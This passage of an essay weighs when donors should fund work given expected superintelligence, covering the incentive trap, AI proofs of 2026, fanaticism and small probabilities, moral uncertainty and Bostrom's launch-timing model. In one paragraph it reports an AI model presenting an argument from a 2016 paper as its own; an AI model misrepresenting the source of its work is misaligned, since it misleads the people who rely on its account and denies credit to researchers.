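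One of his examples, quoted by the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams, is a voyage to Barnard's Star. At 150 kilometres a second, roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto's orbit, the trip would take 12,000 years. If the achievable speed doubles every century, a crew that waits 690 years before leaving can make the trip in 100 and arrive after 790 years in total. A crew that waits much longer than that will arrive later.

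Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, derived a formula for the best departure date. If a trip takes *T* years now and the speed doubles every *h* years, a crew that waits *t* years arrives after *t* + *T*/2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup> years. The total is smallest when:

*t* = (*h*/ln 2) × ln(*T* ln 2/*h*)

Heller considers a trip that would take 100 years at today's speeds and assumes that speed doubles every 15 years, roughly the historical rate from the first steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe.

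| Years of waiting | Length of trip | Total years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 63 | 73 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 33 | 22 | 55 |
| 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 70 | 4 | 74 |

At the best departure date, the trip always takes *h*/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times. A trip shorter than that should start at once. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) found the same rule for computing. If the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, any calculation that takes less than 26 months should start now. Waiting a year to buy a faster computer would finish a 41-month calculation about three months sooner.

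A research group can use the formula too. If its project would take 12 years with present methods, and methods double in speed every three years, the group will finish soonest by waiting a little over four years to start, which puts the finish under nine years from now. But unlike a starship, a research project can usually adopt better methods partway through. Starting early then uses money and effort but does not delay the result, so the calculation matters most for a donor who can spend a sum only once.

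Waiting helps only if progress continues. If speeds stopped improving today, Heller's crew would wait 33 years for nothing and arrive 133 years from now. A crew that had to choose now between leaving at once and leaving in 33 years should still wait, unless it thought the chance of such a halt was above 58 per cent. A crew that could watch progress and change its plans would do better than one committed to either date. Kennedy thought it irrational to put off a voyage for fear of later inventions, because growth might slow, and he considered a sudden leap in technology unlikely. Superintelligence would be a leap of that kind, so someone who expects it soon has more reason to wait than someone who expects the steady growth Kennedy assumed.

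Readers of Centauri Dreams pointed out that progress may depend on people not waiting. In 1982, one of them ran a calculation that took a year on a $100,000 computer and would later take under two hours on a $400 home computer. He did not regret it, because he had learned from writing and testing the code, and because the sales that pay for faster computers would collapse if everyone waited for next year's models. Deferral can therefore be right for one donor even if it would be wrong for all donors to defer.

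### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI settled many of the timeless problems that Bostrom had suggested leaving to later minds. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the results began in May, when an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Roberts reported in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that the company released more than 350 results at once on 6 October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

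Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years working on the Riemann hypothesis without AI. *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, an Off the Kuff blog post that excerpts a news report, describes how he released an incomplete draft on the same day as Alpöge's proof. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considered the draft credible and without major gaps. By Bostrom's measure, those years of work did not bring the answer forward at all. If AI had not produced a proof until 2050, and Masullo's draft had proved sound, his work would have brought the answer forward by more than two decades.

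But most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had proved other theorems on the assumption that it was true. They wanted to know why it was true. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step of a proof. He held back Claude's account in ordinary language, which ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, because he thought it unreadable. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was. Masullo's approach is completely different, so his draft may still help people understand why the hypothesis is true.

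The mathematician Eugenia Cheng went further and doubted that such a proof was mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter and calling it mountaineering. Haggstrom dismissed this objection about process in 2014. It is stronger now that machines can settle a question without explaining the answer, but it is a reason to put off less work only if they remain poor at explaining.

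An early answer is worth most when it changes what people do. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted, held that computers cannot solve certain problems quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that hundreds of papers relied on it, in fields from databases to computational biology. Researchers who had learned in 2006 that it was false would have had 20 more years to look for faster algorithms. The refutation may therefore have mattered more than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would mostly have confirmed what researchers already assumed, even if it had come earlier.

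### What the earlier human work was worth

The AI proofs also drew on human work that a strict policy of deferral might have prevented. In October an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed a proof by the 1990s.

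On Witten's guess, nine more careers would have brought the answer forward by about 30 years. He also expects the proof to make little difference to how physicists work, so having it earlier would have had little practical value, and the nine people were probably better employed elsewhere. Balaban's contribution is harder to judge. His techniques brought the proof forward by only a week if the model could have reinvented them in that time, but they made the proof possible if the model could not have found them at all. Nobody has tested this, for instance by giving a model the same problem without the earlier papers.

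Work by Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba helped a machine settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a rival proof, insisted that the key ideas were theirs, and Scientific American quotes his view that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Yet Bostrom's colleague might have counted their work among the brilliant but unimportant.

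Some of this human work went uncredited. Scientific American reported that one AI result, on packing spheres in very high dimensions, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper, and that the model had presented the argument as its own. Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that a model would use his ideas without crediting him. If more mathematicians keep their ideas private for that reason, later models will have less to build on.

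Years of work on timeless problems also produced people who could direct AI. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then supplied key steps. If all mathematicians had stopped such work in 2014, fewer people could have guided Claude this way in 2026. This is a good argument against everyone deferring, but Bostrom wanted only a few mathematicians to change course.

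In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weak form of a theorem in quantum information and left the strong form for later, unintentionally deferring it until AI could solve it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls giving the problem to an AI model a month before OpenAI solved it and getting almost nowhere. The ten-year delay did little harm, and waiting one more month for a better model led to more progress than the previous decade had. Even so, he would not give up the experience of proving the weaker result, because it taught him that he could solve hard problems.

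### Early and late work on the same risk

Bostrom's distinction is a reason for donors to prefer problems with deadlines, but it doesn't settle when to work on them. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) lists five considerations, one of which, nearsightedness, favours waiting even when the problem is urgent. People can see more clearly what would reduce a threat as it gets closer. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may discover that another risk was greater, that policy would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

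Ord's other four considerations favour starting early. Course setting means finding out whether a movement is heading in the right direction, and a correction saves more if it comes before years of work in the wrong direction. Self-improvement, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner. Growth means using labour or money now to have more of it later, by investing or persuading others to join. Serial depth applies when each stage of a job must wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding researchers at the end cannot replace the missing years. Ord was least sure how much this mattered, since examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

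He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended a decade of building up people, money and influence, followed by more direct research on particular risks. He allowed for some early research to check whether a risk was real, to give the field academic standing and to attract supporters.

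Much of this advice depends on when it is given. Surveys around 2014 gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI. If a movement grows by 20 per cent a year, someone who joins it early adds about 95 people's work after 25 years. Ord's more recent median of 2038 for transformative AI leaves 12 years, in which the same growth would add only about nine people's work. He also warned that growth slows once the most willing people have joined. The dangers are also easier to see than they were in 2014. Both changes favour direct work now, roughly as his original plan intended. How quickly a donor should spend money is a question for economic models.

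### Work that cannot wait for superintelligence

Some people who expect superintelligence would defer almost everything except AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They reason that if alignment fails, other preparations will not matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can handle the rest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject this argument. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and they think many of the resulting problems need attention beforehand.

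MacAskill and Moorhouse accept deferral in some cases, and their clearest example is drug discovery. If AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, searching by hand today helps only until then. Suppose a programme would find a drug in 2030 that chemists would otherwise have found in 2045. If AI makes the search almost free in 2032, patients get the drug only two years earlier, instead of 15. That may still save many lives, so a donor has to compare it with what else the money could do. They also expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that depend on slow experiments. A donor who defers the search for drugs may therefore still want to fund faster clinical trials.

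Leaving a problem to more capable minds fails if the problem arrives before they do. AI of intermediate ability might let a small group seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not easily restore the balance of power, because the group would control it. People can sometimes postpone the problem. Countries could agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that they could use superintelligence to think about how to govern space settlement before it begins.

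The best chance to deal with a problem may also come before the problem arises. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years.

Other work takes time. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not make the negotiators much faster. If people remain in charge, officials will need to understand AI before they make the most important decisions. Voters and company boards often need years to replace a leader, so influencing who will hold power in 2032 may require starting in 2028.

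Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it got there first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that both would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. The expected share is the same, but the first 20 per cent would meet most of a country's needs. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. It would also be in the best position to break its promise, so a treaty might be worth very little without some way to enforce it against the winner.

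Work done now can also change who gets help from advanced AI, and when. Governments could simplify procurement rules and test secure systems so that officials don't have to wait for permission in a crisis. If technology is advancing ten times as fast as before, getting useful advice three months earlier is like getting it two and a half years earlier at the old pace. Developers can also affect the quality of the advice by deciding whether their systems flatter leaders or challenge them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have such systems, because a small group with sole access would be hard to hold to account.

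Under these conditions, some work can still be deferred. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, both of which they expect to arrive late, although they would like at least a few people to become experts. Their argument for preparing early is strongest where delay would let somebody else settle the matter first. For example, if a government puts off a treaty, there may later be nobody who wants to sign it. Proving a theorem can wait, because the theorem will stay the same.

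### Making a problem worse now in the hope of a later cure

Deferring work normally means going without its benefits for a while. Some AI enthusiasts would also accept additional harm. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for committing fully to AI data centres because the world would never meet its climate goals anyway. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, examines the hope behind such proposals, which is that faster AI development will produce a superintelligence able to solve the climate crisis.

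If superintelligence is coming anyway, then by Bostrom's own reasoning the only benefit of extra data centres is that they bring it forward, which this hope overlooks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a climate solution would be worth $1 trillion a year, that the extra computing brings it forward by one year, and that the extra emissions do $500 billion of damage if no solution ever comes and $100 billion if one does. Building the data centres then breaks even when the chance of a solution is about 36 per cent. Someone who credited them with the whole value of superintelligence would approve of them at almost any probability.

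The chapter gives several reasons to put that chance low. Some rest on the limits of earlier AI systems, and these are weaker now that AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations. A better reason is that climate change is largely a problem of coordination. Many countries and companies have to act against their short-term interests, and a cleverer plan may not persuade them. Proving the Riemann hypothesis required no such cooperation. A superintelligence might still invent clean energy so cheap that self-interest was enough, but people would have to build it in time, and it would come too late for those who had already died in floods or heatwaves.

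Superintelligence could also add to the warming. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion reactors produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

A donor who expects superintelligence soon could reasonably give less to research on better solar panels, for the same reason that applies to drug discovery. Cutting emissions is different because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so whoever eventually solves the problem will have to deal with every tonne that people emit in the meantime.

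## Decision theory when probabilities are small or unknown

A donor who has identified the urgent problems still has to decide how much a very small chance of solving them is worth. The simplest rule is to maximise expected value. Decision theorists usually work instead with utility, a measure of how much an outcome should count in a choice. Utility may rise more slowly than the outcome's value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), maximising expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's aims, but it faces challenges from unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. All three arise in deciding whether to fund research on superintelligence.

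### Long odds and enormous prizes

*Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that certainly saves one life with another that has a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation, and many donors would take it. If the chance falls to one in a trillion and the prize rises to ten trillion lives, the expected value is still ten lives, but a donor who takes the gamble will almost certainly save no one when they could have saved one person for certain. Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good, and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure good.

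In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person dies that night.

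Each swap seems worth making, but making all of them is disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, the whole series is worth accepting, so recklessness is almost the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, at some point a tiny fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

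A ceiling on utility is an easy way to get timidity, which sounds like common sense, but it has strange results. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the ceiling. In a coin toss, that person should refuse to raise the prize for heads from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life if doing so added one second of misery on tails. A ceiling on the value of the whole world has a stranger result. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people today would count for almost nothing.

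Recklessness also has absurd implications. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the gamble is worth more than any prize it offers. A reckless person should therefore want to trade whatever they win for another play. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good they could have for certain.

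Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that fanaticism is still the least bad option. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can buy bednets that will certainly save one life, or pay for research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that the research is the better choice. He gives little weight to the feeling that this is mad, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

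Wilkinson's most original argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Nobody knows how much happiness and suffering there was in that civilisation, and no donor can change it. He shows that with the right kind of uncertainty about it, someone who rejects fanaticism must still prefer the long shot when they consider the total value of the world. Yet they also know that they would stop preferring it if archaeologists settled the matter, whatever the answer was. They can avoid this only by letting the choice depend on what actually happened there, which seems just as odd.

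This is a strong argument about consistency, but it doesn't support any particular small probability. A donor could accept fanaticism and still refuse to fund positronium research because an invented probability might be wrong by a factor of a trillion.

### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Part of Monton's case is that people only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long run of similar gambles, but someone taking one-in-a-million gambles would need about 700,000 of them for an even chance of winning once.

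Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that some of their long shots will pay off. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value over a long series of decisions, and should let that preference guide each decision. Both replies work better for odds of one in a thousand than for odds so long that probably no one who ever lives would win.

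The more serious problem is deciding which small probabilities to ignore. In a raffle with a billion tickets and a different prize for each, every outcome has a tiny probability, so a person who ignored all such outcomes would think the raffle worthless. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that a rule of ignoring small probabilities needs some way to tell harmless cases like this from troublesome ones, and that a procedure for telling them apart either lets fanaticism back in or leads to cyclical preferences.

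Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ignores the extreme ends of the range of outcomes unless they are needed to break a tie. It still needs a cut-off, so a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives that falls just below the cut-off is no better than a chance of creating a single life that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a per cent.

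Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off can also be a mistake when small risks add up. Greaves and MacAskill note that people sensibly wear seatbelts and helmets to guard against risks of roughly one in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that this is sensible but denies that it justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices at the same odds. Fastening a seatbelt takes almost no effort, and a driver who does it on every trip reduces a lifetime risk that is not tiny.

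### A large risk and a small contribution

One donor may have only a tiny chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, even if the risk of one is several per cent. People who worry about AI often cite the size of the risk to argue that the problems with tiny probabilities don't apply to them, but those problems depend on how much the donor changes the risk. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. They think it approximately right to scale this down in proportion, so a gift of $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. Greaves and colleagues calculate that £10,000 spent at a similar rate does as much expected good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with about four for the best near-term charities. A donor who gives to reduce AI risk instead of to those charities therefore saves about four fewer lives, and the gift will almost certainly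 make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks this description gives too much importance to the donor's own part. What matters is how things turn out, and neither outcome is improbable. If the risk is 5 per cent, the gift lowers it to 4.99999999 per cent. Similarly, a voter whose candidate already has a fair chance of winning must decide whether raising that chance very slightly is worth giving up an hour of television.

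For a donor who follows Monton, the value of the gift depends on which description is used. If the donor ignores only improbable outcomes, a catastrophe with a probability of 5 per cent stays in the calculation, and the gift keeps its full expected value. If the donor ignores small differences in probability, the gift is worth nothing. But then 100,000 donors with $10,000 each would all keep their money, although together they could fund the whole $1 billion programme. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

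Tarsney shows that neither capping utility nor ignoring extreme outcomes reliably prevents fanatical choices when someone can slightly change a middling probability, as he says they can in nearly every practical case. He thinks people who dislike fanaticism should instead hold that reason permits them to have no settled preference in such cases, and he does not conclude that everyone must be a fanatic. This view permits a donor to buy bednets but gives no argument that others should do the same.

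### When nobody knows whether a grant helps

So far the donor has known that the gift reduces the risk, if only slightly. But AI safety work can backfire, as can research on deflecting asteroids. A grant to make AI systems follow instructions more reliably might prevent a disaster, but it might also make the systems easier to sell, and the revenue would help fund more powerful ones.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness about effects like these. Simple cluelessness applies to everyday acts like a trip to the shops, which changes who meets whom and so which people are born centuries later. Nobody has any reason to think those effects good rather than bad, so they plausibly cancel out in expectation. The safety grant involves complex cluelessness, because there are reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. That makes it much harder to assume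 that the effects cancel.

One response is to use a range of probabilities. If the evidence allows any probability from 45 to 60 per cent that the grant helps, and the grant otherwise does equal harm, its expected value lies between minus 10 per cent and plus 20 per cent of the value of a grant that was sure to help. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious population estimate, a $1 million grant that was sure to help would gain a million lives in expectation. The expected effect of the uncertain grant therefore ranges from 100,000 lives lost to 200,000 gained, while $1 million of bednets saves 250, leaving out the bednets' effects on later centuries.

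The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has explored a permissive rule, under which a choice is acceptable unless some alternative is better under every probability in the range. Neither the nets nor the grant is better than the other under every probability, so the donor may choose either. Mogensen worries that the same reasoning undermines the usual rankings of charities, because the distant effects of nets are also uncertain.

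Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right for the field as a whole, but it may not hold for a particular grant. A donor can reduce this uncertainty by choosing work with less commercial use, such as studying how to verify a treaty.

There may also be considerations that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. Such people would probably have overlooked the value of science, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill propose adding a catch-all possibility to the calculation for everything the donor has missed. The donor can still use the same method, but has to give the catch-all a probability and a value with almost nothing to base them on.

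### Crucial considerations

Bostrom calls an idea that could overturn a whole plan a "crucial consideration". For example, discovering that a line of safety research mainly speeds up AI would be a reason to stop funding it. *Superintelligence 29* summarises his advice as looking for such ideas and preferring projects that are "robustly positive", meaning good in many scenarios and on many moral views. He recommended strategic analysis and building a network of people, including well-informed donors, who could respond to new arguments.

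One member of the reading group objected that this sounded like ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix of the two. If they have no reason to expect more black balls than red in the second urn, their chance of winning is the same with either. By the same reasoning, a donor who turns down a speculative grant with a higher expected value because its odds are unclear is accepting fewer expected lives saved in order to feel more certain.

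The same reader offered a partial defence of preferring robust projects. If people tend to overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, they will overrate speculative projects most, and a preference for robust ones would correct the error. This is plausible, particularly for a funder who picks the highest of a hundred uncertain estimates. But it is a reason for the funder to lower the estimates and then maximise expected value as before.

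Bostrom's search for crucial considerations can be justified without such a defence, by the value of the information it might produce. Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 2 units. If a donor could learn the outcome in advance and fund the project only if it would do good, the expected value would be 6. The information is therefore worth up to 4 units, twice as much as the project itself, but only if someone can discover it while there is still time to act.

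### How long a difference lasts

A grant that helps today might make no difference in a thousand years. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether the importance of the future grows faster with distance in time than people's ability to predictably influence it shrinks. The forecasting record is not encouraging. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance within about five years, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead.

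Tarsney compares near-term projects with attempts to move the world into a better persistent state. One of his models assumes that humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. The other assumes that people settle space and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. He counts the far future as starting 1,000 years from now and chooses empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

A simplified calculation, with figures that are not Tarsney's, shows how the Earth-bound model works. If a $1 million grant raises humanity's chance of survival by one in 100 million, in a world of ten billion people, it gains 100 expected years of life for every year that the difference lasts. Spending the same money on bednets saves 250 children, or about 15,000 years of life. Which option gains more depends on the yearly chance that some later event, such as another catastrophe, wipes out the difference.

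| Yearly chance that the difference disappears | Expected years of life gained after the first 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 900,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the average depends on the most hopeful one. For a donor who gives the top row a 98 per cent chance and the bottom row 2 per cent, the grant's expected benefit is about 18,000 years of life, which is more than the nets provide. The average depends far more on the most hopeful row if people settle space. If the grant's effect is ten times less likely to disappear each year, its total value is about ten times greater on Earth, but about 10,000 times greater in an expanding civilisation.

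Tarsney therefore reaches a mixed conclusion. Allowing for uncertainty makes the case for longtermism look robust to anyone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, the case then depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, so the donor again faces the problem of fanaticism.

### Risk aversion can point either way

Philosophers disagree about whether risk aversion strengthens the case for longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill say that it seems to, which fits the intuition that a cautious person should care more about preventing catastrophe. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) leaves the question open. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that risk aversion can reverse longtermist advice, to the point of favouring earlier extinction over later.

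His argument depends on the possibility that a long future would be terrible. If survival has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of leading to one worth −100, its expected value is 40, while extinction is worth 0. A risk-averse theory gives more weight to worse outcomes, for instance by squaring the probability of doing better. The good future then has a weight of 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 0.49 and the bad one the remaining 0.51. Survival is now worth 49 − 51 = −2, which is less than extinction.

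Most people will take this as a reason to doubt either the theory or the figures. With a 90 per cent chance of a good future, the same formula gives survival a value of 62. Pettigrew disagrees with Greaves and MacAskill about whether extinction is the worst realistic outcome. A risk-averse donor who fears a miserable future more than an empty one has a reason to work on how AI systems treat people and other minds, because that would improve the future rather than just prolong it.

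### Splitting the money between worldviews

Donors are also uncertain about morality. One approach is to treat moral theories like any other uncertain facts and maximise expected value across them. A donor might be 99 per cent confident that only near-term effects matter, and 1 per cent confident in a view on which AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. If the two views share a common scale, AI safety scores at least 0.01 × 4,000 = 40 against 1 for bednets, so under this approach the donor should give it all the money. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same approach requires anyone who gives reckless theories any credence at all to act recklessly.

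Open Philanthropy adopted an alternative called worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs, such as that future generations matter enormously and that AI may soon transform the world. The funder gives each plausible worldview a share of the budget and spends that share as well as possible by that worldview's standards. If the shares matched the donor's confidence, $1 million would be split into $990,000 for near-term causes and $10,000 for AI safety.

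Splitting money across worldviews has practical advantages for a large funder. The best opportunities in any field run out, so the hundredth million usually buys less than the first. Staff who work in several fields also learn enough to move money quickly if a worldview turns out to be right. A donor with $1,000 gets little from either advantage, and has to justify splitting on the principle that one worldview shouldn't receive everything just because the stakes would be higher if it were true.

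Critics mainly object that the shares are arbitrary. If global health and poverty reduction count as two worldviews instead of one, near-term causes may get twice as much. Fixed shares can also miss good opportunities. If AI safety work is urgent this year, both sides might gain if the poverty budget were lent to it and more were repaid later, although a lender who expects transformative AI within five years may doubt that repayment will be worth much. And the money left with bednets could have saved far more lives elsewhere if Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures are right.

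*A case against strong longtermism* recommends diversification and well-supported ways of reducing existential risk, which people with different values could all endorse. Their agreement need not depend on guesses about the size of the future. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, cutting the risk by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill assume this reduction would cost $1 billion, which makes it about a third as cost-effective as bednets. If safety work were four times as effective as they assume, it would be a better choice than bednets even for someone who gave future generations no weight.

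## Models of how long to wait before launching superintelligence

Someone who cares only about people now alive has reason to want superintelligence soon as well as safe, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk of extinction such a person should accept for those cures, and how long they should wait for the risk to fall. This person-affecting view differs from the one in his 2003 paper on astronomical waste, which was mainly about people who might live later.

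The paper does not claim to give an all-things-considered answer. Bostrom leaves the question of future generations for later work and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without a cure for ageing everyone now alive will die within decades. He prefers this to some critics' comparison with Russian roulette, since a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

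### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

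(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The break-even risk would be 98.6 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good. It would be only 33 per cent if medical gains from superintelligence added just 20 years, so that people could expect 60 years instead of 40.

According to a footnote in the paper, the risk can also be read as the share of people who would die. One reader pointed out that the model therefore gives a 97 per cent chance of extinction the same score as killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he never meant 97 per cent as an acceptable risk, only as the point below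 which life expectancy rises. He added that people who care about equality might object more to the certain killing, because it leaves some with so much and others with nothing.

### Waiting for the risk to fall

A patient may put off an operation in the hope of a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly hazard of death before the launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the hazard afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when that risk has dropped to:

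(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is a risk of about 19 per cent. At that level, another year of research would cut the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to see a successful launch, so the loss is also about two points.

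*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for a wide range of assumptions, including these.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
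| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also favours one because the work is soon done. The best wait is longest when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. At a starting risk of 99 per cent, the best wait is 35.5 years if progress is 1 per cent a year, and it is best never to launch if there is no progress.

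In this model, faster safety research benefits both people who want superintelligence soon and people who fear a catastrophe. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, raising the rate of safety progress from 10 to 50 per cent a year shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 3.9. It also cuts the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 3 per cent and raises life expectancy from about 910 years to 1,230. But the rate of progress is an assumption that isn't linked to spending, so donors can't use the model to estimate what faster progress would cost.

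The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is under 0.8 per cent of the world's eight billion people. Bostrom's figure is 2.5 per cent because he gives everyone the same risk of death at every age, whereas most people's risk is low now and will rise later. With the actual death rate, his formula gives a wait of almost 20 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year. On his other assumptions, the right answer is between 9.4 and 20 years, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

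### Discounting, better lives and extra years that count for less

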